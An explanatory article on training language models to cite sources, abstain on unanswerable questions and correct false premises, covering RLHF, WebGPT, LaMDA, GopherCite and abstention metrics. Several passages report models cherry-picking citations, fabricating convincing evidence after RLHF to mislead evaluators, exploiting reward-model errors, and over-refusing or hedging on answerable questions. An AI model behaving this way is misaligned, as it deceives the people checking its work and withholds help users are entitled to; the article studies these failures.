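# Training language models to cite sources and to decline unanswerable or false-premise questions

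## What it means to cite a source, abstain, or correct a premise

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. It can therefore produce something that looks like an answer to almost any question, whether or not a sound answer exists. Since 2021, developers have used further training to teach models two habits that counter this. The first is attribution, or tying a claim to an identified source that supports it. The second is declining or correcting a question that has no sound answer.

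Suppose a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. "Jane Austen" is a good response, and citing an encyclopedia would make it easier to check. "Charlotte Brontë" is a bad response. "I'm not certain enough to say" is also a bad response, called over-refusal, because the model could have answered correctly.

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph on American wildlife law and asks the model to find the name of a 1937 treaty in it. The paragraph says that a treaty that year prohibited the hunting of right and gray whales, but it doesn't give the treaty's name. A few words later, it mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A good response says that the paragraph does not name the treaty. A bad one answers with the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which appears nearby and looks plausible. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) provides both the question and this wrong answer.

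Finally, suppose someone asks why Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. Einstein did win the prize, but the committee singled out his discovery of the law of the photoelectric effect. A fluent explanation of how relativity persuaded the committee would be a bad response. "I don't know" would be hardly better, because it leaves the mistake uncorrected. A good response points out the wrong assumption and explains what the prize was for.

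The model should respond to the treaty question with an abstention, which means declining to answer because it does not know the answer or because none can be given. It should respond to the Einstein question with a premise correction, which tells the user which assumption in the question is wrong, with or without a further answer. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) uses "hedging" for both.

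### Why a question may have no answer

A question is unanswerable if it has no correct direct answer, or if the model cannot reach one from the information available to it. The term covers several different situations that call for different responses.

Some questions have an answer that a particular model has not learned, such as who won an election held after its training data ends. The model should abstain or, better still, look the answer up if it has a search tool. Whether a question is of this kind depends on the model as much as on the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that gathers 20 data sets, therefore treats some questions as unanswerable only if the correct answer has changed since the latest training cut-off.

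Other questions have no known answer, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, and more detail from the user would not help. The model should abstain and say that nobody knows, because a bare "I don't know" suggests that the user might find the answer elsewhere.

An underspecified question lacks a detail that would make it answerable. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The useful response is to ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it. Sometimes the missing detail is what the user is referring to. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of a user asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out. More than one film has that title, so the model can ask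 which one the user means or give the date of each.

The treaty question is different again, because its answer is missing only from the supplied text. Researchers call a task open-book when the model must answer from supplied or retrieved documents, and closed-book when it must answer from what it learned in training. A model may well have learned in training that the treaty was the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling. If the user wants only what the paragraph contains, the model should abstain. Otherwise, it can add the name if it makes clear that the name comes from outside the paragraph.

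False-premise questions assume something untrue, and the right response is to correct the premise. They overlap with questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer. Itai and colleagues pair "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*, and class the second as a gap in the model's knowledge. It could equally be classed as a false-premise question, because it assumes that the novel exists. If a model cannot rule out an obscure book of that title, its best answer is "I don't know of a novel by that name."

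These distinctions affect how to read test results. Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including a caveat or a remark on what makes the question unanswerable. Under that definition, "I don't know" earns the same credit for the Einstein question as a proper correction. They use a second language model to grade the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a hand-checked sample. A refusal on grounds of harm differs from all of these cases because the model may well have a correct answer but withholds it to avoid doing damage, as with a request for a lock-picking tutorial.

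### How developers train the behaviour

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. If prompted with "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. At each position in an example response, training adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. To teach abstention, a developer includes prompts like the one about the treaty, paired with responses stating that the text does not contain the answer.

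SFT supplies examples to imitate. It does not tell the model that one response is better than another. For that, developers collect comparisons: people see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. For each pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

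loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a is the response the rater preferred, b is the other response and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, here the probability that a rater would prefer a. Suppose the rater preferred the correction of the Einstein question to the invented explanation. If the reward model scores the correction 2 points higher, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the invented explanation 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Over many such pairs, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses raters prefer.

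In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is not the whole objective. What the algorithm tries to make large, on average over the model's responses, is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, fresh from SFT, gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it used to be, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability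 distribution lies from another. A larger β, as Lambert notes, keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If the reward model gave high scores to any answer with a citation, a model trained without the penalty would learn to add citations to every answer, whether or not they were relevant.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the version of this recipe that became standard. Its team used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two contractors who produced training data agreed only about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns from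 inconsistent judgements. Since late 2024 developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from an automatic check, such as a match with a known answer.

### Attribution is not truth

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard for judging citations that much later work adopted, called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). In the simplest case, a system offers a set of passages P in support of a sentence s that a reader can understand on its own. The sentence is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s".

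Most sentences in a conversation depend on context for their meaning. In the paper's example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25 years old. Before the test can be applied, that reply has to be expanded into a full statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage doesn't state his age, but the reply passes because his age follows from two dates the passage does give, his birth on 25 February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968. Other inferences are more doubtful. If a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a reader can conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only by already knowing that those three films make up the trilogy.

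Human raters apply the standard in two stages. They first see the response without the source and judge whether they can understand all of it. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because raters who can see it tend to forgive vague wording. If the response is clear, the raters then see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the response, so one unsupported detail fails the whole response. Five raters judged each example in the original study, and the AIS score is the percentage of understandable responses that the majority passed.

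A claim can meet the AIS standard without being true, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge, and they treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. Suppose a model answers the treaty question with the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling and cites the user's paragraph. The claim is true, but the citation fails because the paragraph does not contain the name. Now suppose a web page wrongly states that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and a model repeats this with a link to the page. The response is false but meets the standard. A high AIS score therefore means that readers can trace the claims to their sources, but how much they should believe those claims still depends on how reliable the sources are.

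### Measuring abstention

When a question has an answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. On an unanswerable question, it can only abstain or give an answer it should not have given. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) build the usual measures from counts of these five outcomes.

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model attempts. Accuracy on attempted questions is the share of attempts that are correct. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on such questions. The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

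Suppose three imaginary models take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The first always abstains. The second never abstains and gets 70 of the answerable questions right. The third is selective. It gets 60 of the answerable questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. It abstains on 80 of the unanswerable questions and answers the other 20.

| Measure | Always abstains | Never abstains | Selective |
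|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | undefined | 35% | 63% |
| Abstention recall | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Abstention precision | 50% | undefined | 76% |
| Over-refusal rate | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Right outcomes, out of all 200 | 50% | 35% | 70% |

The model that always abstains has perfect recall but is useless. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, only partly reveals this problem, since it is 0.67 for this model and 0.78 for the selective one. Only coverage and the over-refusal rate show the problem clearly, so a claim that training has improved abstention means little without at least one of them.

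Papers also define the same metric differently. Kirichenko and colleagues compute recall from the labels alone, as in the table. Wen and colleagues add wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, in effect treating them as cases where the model should have abstained. This lowers the selective model's recall from 80 to 70 per cent. Over-refusal strictly means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly, but the usual formula counts every abstention on an answerable question, including those the model would have got wrong.

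Accuracy on attempted questions combines two faults, wrong answers to answerable questions and any answers to unanswerable ones. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five fairly small models and found that confidence in an answer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, but barely distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. Separating the two faults therefore matters in practice, because a developer who only blocks low-confidence answers will miss much of the second. Evaluating premise correction also requires counting false challenges, in which the model disputes a true premise. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises, it disputed true and false ones alike, with 57 per cent false challenges.

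The always-abstaining model has a real counterpart in the data set that made unanswerable questions a regular part of machine reading, the task of answering questions about a given text. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 questions that crowdworkers had written to be impossible to answer from the paragraph. Each question had to be about the paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type, such as the Bald Eagle Protection Act in the treaty example.

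The best system they tried scored 85.8 on the original test and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. These scores, also called F1, measure the overlap in words with the correct answer on a scale of 100. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions were unanswerable. When people or machines wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half the time they gave the exact tempting answer that the crowdworkers had picked out.

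## 2021 to 2022: Human feedback trains models to quote their evidence

RLHF can make a model more accurate only if the people who compare its answers can tell which ones are accurate, and often they can't. If two responses give different reasons why the water in a toilet bowl moves on windy days, a rater who knows nothing about plumbing must either research the question or pick the response that sounds better. A reward model trained on such picks will learn to score fluency. Raters can much more easily judge whether a quoted passage supports a response. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, made this point in an interview with Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He said that showing a rater a bare answer about how long George Washington lived is "stupid" because the rater needs trustworthy information to check it against.

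In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler, Tay and colleagues had already complained that language models could not support their statements by citing documents they had learned from. They were concerned with what people want from a search engine. OpenAI and DeepMind wanted citations for raters as well as users.

### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that researches a question on the web before answering it. Because GPT-3 reads and writes only text, the team built a text-based browser for it. At each step the model receives a summary containing the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions, the part of the page now in view and the number of actions left. It replies with a single command, such as sending a query to the Bing search engine, following a link, finding a phrase on the page, scrolling or going back.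 It has no memory of earlier steps beyond the summary.

One command lets the model quote a page by writing out a passage. If the browser finds that text on the current page, it stores the passage as a reference, together with the page's title and domain. Browsing ends when the model issues a command to stop, or when it reaches a limit on actions or on the total length of its references. The model must have at least one reference to answer. It then receives the question and the references and writes about a paragraph, with bracketed numbers pointing to the sources. The model can also stop by labelling the question nonsensical or controversial, in which case it writes no answer.

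A pretrained model has not been trained on these commands, so contractors first demonstrated them. They answered about 6,000 questions using a graphical version of the browser, taking an average of 15 minutes each. Over 90 per cent of the questions came from ELI5, a data set drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI then used SFT to train GPT-3 models of three sizes to imitate the contractors' commands. The largest had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

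For the reward model, contractors compared pairs of answers with references and did not have to do any research of their own. They rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and gave an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of them, using only the overall verdicts. Two contractors agreed 73 per cent of the time, about the same rate as for OpenAI's instruction-following models, so having references did not make the answers easy to compare. Each comparison took around ten minutes. Later developers avoided some of this labour by using automatic citation rewards. These build on checks like the one in *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), which uses a second model to test whether a passage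 entails an answer.

The best version of WebGPT used best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. The model produces n complete answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model unchanged but takes more computation for every question. When the largest model used 64 answers, raters preferred the result to a single answer from the same SFT model 68 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model achieved only 58 per cent, and combining the two methods brought little further gain. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and evaluate the information afterwards. They also suggested that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied and more easily exploits the reward model's mistakes.

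Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues credited human feedback with the margin above 50 per cent, because imitation alone should not take a model past that point. The figure was 69 per cent against the highest-voted Reddit answers. For that comparison, the team removed all citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who received only brief instructions. The 69 per cent is therefore evidence that the answers were good, but it does not measure the quality of the citations.

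A rater who sees only the passages a model selected cannot see what it left out. As Nakano and colleagues acknowledged, their procedure rewards a model for citing whatever raters find convincing, even if this misrepresents the evidence as a whole. OpenAI warned in its announcement that citations would eventually not be enough to judge accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick its sources. The researchers thought they already saw early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

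One test of the effect of wording used 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, with a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened and the affirming one was why the government faked it. Models of every size gave inaccurate answers more often to the affirming questions. The test had only 60 questions, however. The models' answers also still contradicted the false beliefs more often than they supported them.

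*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives more direct evidence of the danger. Models fabricated evidence for wrong answers both before and after RLHF, but human evaluators found the post-RLHF fabrications more convincing. The models also picked fragments from a reference passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which made errors hard to catch even for evaluators who checked the passage. These findings come from reading individual examples, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is. Nakano and colleagues had proposed debate as a remedy, with models searching for evidence both for and against a claim.

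### LaMDA

Google's chatbot LaMDA learned to use sources purely by imitation. In *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers went through 4,000 conversations, checked the model's factual claims with a search tool, and rewrote its replies to match what they found, adding web addresses. SFT on these corrections taught LaMDA to draft a reply, search, and revise. In one conversation, its draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The search results did not support this, and the final reply instead mentioned Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link. Raters could trace 73.2 per cent of replies that made claims about the world to known sources, and 65 per cent of replies that needed a citation had one. People with access to the same tools did far better.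 A link without a quotation also leaves the reader to find the relevant passage.

### GopherCite

GopherCite, which DeepMind published in March 2022, shows the reader the passage that supports its answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The system passes the user's question to Google Search unchanged, and the model reads long extracts from the resulting pages, so it does not learn to browse.

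The model's response has three parts, which special markers separate: a short answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. For a question about Scooby-Doo's breed, the answer is "A Great Dane dog" and the quotation is a sentence that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of a response splits into two factors:

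P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

The model thus generates an answer first and then selects a quotation to go with it. The quotation may be unrelated to how the model arrived at the answer, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure a connection. Filan suggested to Irving, who worked on GopherCite, that the training in effect rewards the model for confabulating convincing evidence. Irving replied that the model has at least read the document before it answers, and that a single quotation was only a building block for later systems in which an opposing model could respond with its own quotations.

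A simple program guarantees that the quotations are exact. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of about 32,000. It can choose any of them while writing the answer, but once it opens a quotation, the program blocks every token that would depart from the retrieved text. After "their talking Great", for example, the model can continue with "Dane" but not with "Poodle". It can also close the quotation or begin another extract. The program restricts page titles in the same way. It doesn't check whether a quotation supports the answer, so the model has to learn that from human ratings.

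Training began with SFT, for which no suitable examples existed. OpenAI had paid people to write examples, but the team showed Gopher a few samples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate responses. Contractors rated these, and the team kept only the good ones. It trained GopherCite on about 5,000 of them for only 60 steps, to teach the format while changing the model as little as possible. The model then quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time, even without the blocking program.

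The contractors rated whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. Raters marked this answer as supported, because a web page stated exactly that, but not plausible. Another question asked about a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team. The answer "Castleford" was plausible but not supported, because the quotation mentioned only the team. As written, this test of support is stricter than AIS, because the instructions told raters to reject any answer they knew was false.

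The raters also chose the better of two responses, and the team used these choices to train a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Like the raters, the model received only the question, the answer and the quotation, without the rest of the page. Besides predicting the raters' choices, it learned to predict whether a response was both plausible and supported. Its 33,242 training pairs included 5,817 that the team constructed from a fact-checking data set. Some of these paired an answer and its genuine supporting quotation with the same answer followed by random sentences, to teach the reward model to check the evidence.

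The reward model then supplied the score for reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty. It was also used to choose among candidate answers to a question by best-of-n sampling, which DeepMind calls reranking. The team ran the full cycle of rating and training four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5.

Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google searches, and 121 from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of responses that raters found both plausible and supported when the system had to answer every question.

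| System | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, single answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5 | – |

The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the differences between the two reranked systems are inconclusive. The gain from reranking is much larger than these margins and is consistent with OpenAI's experience. Menick and colleagues also suspected that reinforcement learning had made the candidates too similar for choosing among 64 to help much. On ELI5, raters preferred GopherCite to the top Reddit answer 42.9 per cent of the time. This figure is not comparable with WebGPT's 69 per cent, because DeepMind kept only Reddit answers that cited a source, and these tend to be better than average.

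### Abstaining by score

GopherCite can also decline to answer. The system generates candidate answers, and the reward model picks the best one. If that answer scores below a fixed threshold that the operator sets, the system returns "I don't know" instead. Raising the threshold lowers coverage but should improve the remaining answers.

With the threshold set so that the system attempted 70 per cent of questions, the share of attempted answers that raters found "good", meaning both plausible and supported, rose from 80 to just over 90 per cent on NaturalQuestions and from 67 to just over 80 per cent on ELI5. The next table converts these percentages into approximate outcomes for 100 questions.

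| Outcome per 100 questions | NaturalQuestions, all attempted | NaturalQuestions, 70% attempted | ELI5, all attempted | ELI5, 70% attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 80 | 63 | 67 | 56 |
| Poor answer | 20 | 7 | 33 | 14 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

On NaturalQuestions, the threshold removes 13 poor answers and 17 good ones, so more than half of the abstentions are over-refusals. On ELI5, it removes 19 poor answers and 11 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a poor answer does. If a good answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the threshold improves the total score on NaturalQuestions only if a poor answer loses more than about 1.3 points. On ELI5, where the system makes more mistakes, a penalty of about 0.6 points is enough.

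Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite always to answer. The surrounding system then uses a reward model's score to decide whether to replace the answer with "I don't know". The researchers also tried using the probability GopherCite assigned to its own response, but the reward model's score was better at separating good responses from poor ones. WebGPT could instead learn to dodge questions in its own text, because some of its human demonstrations did so.

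Keeping the decision to decline outside the model lets an operator make the system more or less cautious without retraining it. Learned answer selectors, developed in 2025 and 2026, also rely on a separate judgement of this kind. The drawback is that the user sees the same "I don't know" whether the score was low because the search failed, the model chose a bad quotation, or the question has no answer.

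The experiment also did not specifically test unanswerable questions. For NaturalQuestions, the team kept only questions for which the data set supplied an answer. The results therefore show that the score can separate good answers from poor ones, but not that it can identify questions with no answer. Wagner's later results with confidence scores are a reason not to assume that a score that can do one can also do the other.

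### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues' main caveat was that a quotation can support an answer that is false. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit misconceptions. When raters saw the quotations, they judged 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When they instead compared the answers alone with the data set's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2 per cent both true and informative.

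Gopher had scored 21.2 per cent on that second measure without any of this training, so learning to cite made almost no difference. The share of truthful answers, which includes non-answers such as "I have no comment", fell from 31.0 to 22.4 per cent because GopherCite had almost stopped giving truthful non-answers and had not replaced them with true answers.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters rated both answers plausible and supported, although their instructions required evidence that the answer was true. Their comments suggest they noticed the problem, but the instructions did not cover slogans and fiction.

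WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75 per cent of its answers true and 54 per cent both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues thought this was because Bing filters out some unreliable pages and because they had told raters to favour trustworthy sources. GopherCite's raters saw the title of each page but not its address, and one version of their instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. That may explain part of the gap, though the two systems also differed in their underlying models and search engines. WebGPT still made errors of the same kind, telling one questioner that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". *Verifiable by Design* (2024) had more success, reporting that models became more truthful after they were trained to quote from their pre-training data.

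TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, so supported falsehoods are probably rarer among answers to ordinary questions, though how much rarer is unknown. In *GopherCite*, a blog post announcing the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described the 80 per cent on NaturalQuestions as questions answered correctly and with satisfactory evidence, but the raters had judged whether answers were plausible and supported, not whether they were correct. When Filan asked how many of those answers were correct, Irving thought that errors were infrequent but had no figure.

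Better raters would not remove every such error, because some true answers have no source to quote. Many articles debunk the idea that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and GopherCite answered correctly by quoting one. Few sources say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must support every answer with a quotation can easily find the company's slogan but may find no source for the truth. Menick and colleagues saw the same difficulty with negative claims in general. To support the statement that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to go through every president's occupations, but GopherCite could offer only one quotation.

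## 2021 to 2023: Training against false premises, from research data sets to Gemini

Learning to cite sources did little to make models question what users told them. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with its standard RLHF recipe, sometimes did too. The team asked InstructGPT and GPT-3, which lacked the extra training, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote that sock-eaters taste "the essence of enlightenment". InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believed a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and it left people to decide for themselves why eating socks mattered to them.

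*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes this exchange as an example of the simple mistakes OpenAI's model still made. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the mistake and did not measure how common it was. They suspected that the training set contained few prompts with false premises, and that the model did not generalise well to them.

They also described a seemingly opposite mistake. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They suspected this happened because raters were told to reward humility about what can be known. Raters may have favoured hedged answers, which the reward model then learned to favour too. The sock reply contains both mistakes. It has many caveats, including that no hard scientific evidence supports the theories,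 but no statement that eating socks is a bad idea. A model can therefore learn to sound cautious without learning to correct a false premise.

The order of priorities given to raters may also have contributed. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness while they were producing training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. In the evaluation instructions, it included the false-premise question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" and explained that an answer should refute the premise, not reply that the matter is unclear. The researchers were considering training the model to refuse some requests, but worried that it might over-generalise and refuse innocuous ones. For both the sock and pumpkin mistakes, they proposed collecting more prompts designed to make the model fail.

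This remedy assumes that the model could have rejected the premise if training had shown it how. That is plausible for the question about socks, but less so for one that rests on a subtle misunderstanding of physics, because the model may have learned the same misunderstanding. Examples can train a model to use facts it has already learned, but they can't supply every fact it lacks. Four research data sets from 2021 to 2023 help to show when a model lacks the facts and when it fails to use them.

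### Extracting assumptions and checking them

*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) proposed a system that checks a question's assumptions before answering it. The question in the title assumes that a linguist invented the lightbulb, and anyone who answers with a name accepts that assumption. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. In January 2021, Google answered the title question with Thomas Edison. Bing answered 1896 when asked for the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, although she did not discover it.

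The proposed system works in three steps. The first extracts a question's presuppositions, using a program that parses the question's grammar and applies rules to certain words. "Which linguist" yields the statement that some linguist did the thing in question, "Ecuador's flag" yields the statement that Ecuador has a flag, and a verb such as "discover" implies that whatever follows it is true. One of the researchers checked 162 of the program's statements and found that 134 were genuine presuppositions of the question. Some of the others were wrong because the rules ignore meaning. The rule for possessives, for instance, turns "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

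In the second step, a language model checks whether any sentence in a Wikipedia article entails the presupposition. If none does, the third step inserts the presupposition into a template. Asked when *Back to the Future Part 4* comes out, the system replies that the question is unanswerable because it could not verify that there is a time when the film comes out. Kim and colleagues avoided calling the presupposition false because evidence for it might exist outside the article. This explanation is more informative than "unanswerable" but weaker than a premise correction.

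To find out whether people wanted such explanations, the team showed five participants at Google responses to 100 unanswerable questions. The participants preferred an explanation that named the failed presupposition to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable. They also preferred it to that statement followed by a random sentence on the same topic, so they were not simply choosing the longer response. Because the researchers had polished the explanations by hand and chosen questions they were sure contained a failed presupposition, the study shows how useful a perfect system would be.

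The actual system fell well short of that, mainly because of the second step. On 228 presuppositions, the best verification method was right 79 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for always giving the more common label. Its advantage was larger on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels and so gives the rarer one equal weight. There it scored 0.60, against 0.44. But adding presuppositions and the verification results to the input of an existing question-answering model raised its accuracy at spotting unanswerable questions only from 69.5 to 70.3 per cent. One question it newly got right was who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office*. The original model had answered with an actress who voiced a different character, while the modified one correctly classified the question as unanswerable from the article.

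Later developers replaced the grammar rules with language models, but many still extracted presuppositions first and then checked them. Checking is still the weakest step. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that do better on false-premise questions also tend to challenge more premises that are true.

### Mistakes that people really make

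Kim and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions from NaturalQuestions that begin with words such as "who" or "when", and agreed that 30 were unanswerable because of an unverifiable presupposition. Allowing for other types of question, they estimated that such presuppositions account for about 21 per cent of all unanswerable questions in the collection. Unverifiable presuppositions are not always false, though, and the estimate depends on one Wikipedia article per question.

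Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, looked for false presuppositions in 8,466 questions they collected from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the source of most of WebGPT's questions and many of GopherCite's. One person asked how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, since the two should balance out. The question assumes that both forces act on the same object, but they act on different objects, so they do not cancel.

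Finding and correcting such mistakes takes expertise that most annotators lack, so the team showed them the most upvoted reply to each question, which often came from someone who knew the subject. Two annotators decided independently whether the reply identified a false presupposition, and a third settled disagreements. If it did identify one, the annotators wrote down the presupposition and a correction.

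About 26 per cent of the questions contained a false presupposition. Another group, working with the same forum, found only 10 per cent because it did not count questions whose assumptions a reply had only partly rejected. Experts also ask questions with false premises. Yu and colleagues found them in a quarter of 48 unanswerable questions that specialists in language technology had asked about research papers.

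In a sample of 50 false-premise questions from the forum, the mistake was often hard to see. Some people stated it openly, as in a question that assumed water must reach 100 degrees to become steam. Others left it implicit, as in a question about how martial artists punch a cement block without breaking a hand, which assumes that the block is strong. According to the top reply, it is not. About a fifth of the sample assumed a false connection between facts, as the question about Newton's law does.

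Yu and colleagues trained several small classifiers to detect false presuppositions and compared them with people. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Who or what judged the question | Information available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No judgement: always "no false presupposition" | – | 42.9 |
| Classifier | Question only | 66.9 |
| Classifier | Question and retrieved Wikipedia passages | 66.3 |
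| Classifier | Question and top Reddit reply | 75.6 |
| People | Question and their own web search | 70.9 |
| People | Question and top Reddit reply | 85.1 |

The Reddit reply helped the classifiers a great deal, but the Wikipedia passages made no real difference. The classifiers could use good evidence, but the retrieval system seldom found any. Yu and colleagues attributed 86 per cent of the retrieval-based classifier's missed false presuppositions to passages that were off topic, did not address the presupposition, or addressed it too indirectly. GopherCite had a similar problem with negative claims, which few sources state outright.

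These classifiers are small by today's standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. People who could search the web scored only 70.9. When the researchers analysed 44 of their errors, 43 per cent came from disagreement about what a question meant or whether its mistake was serious enough to correct, and a further 23 per cent came from websites that contradicted each other. RLHF raters face the same difficulties when they compare a premise correction with a fluent direct answer, so the human results remain relevant.

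Explaining the mistake was harder than detecting it. Yu and colleagues told a second set of models that a question contained a false presupposition and asked them to correct it. On a scale from 0 to 3, raters gave an average of 0.6 to corrections that models wrote from Wikipedia passages and 2.7 to corrections by annotators. The best model with access to the Reddit reply averaged 1.9. The researchers also asked a version of InstructGPT the Newton question several times. It wrote fluently about the right law of physics, but no response pointed out that the two forces act on different objects, and one wrongly claimed that the reaction is not always instantaneous.

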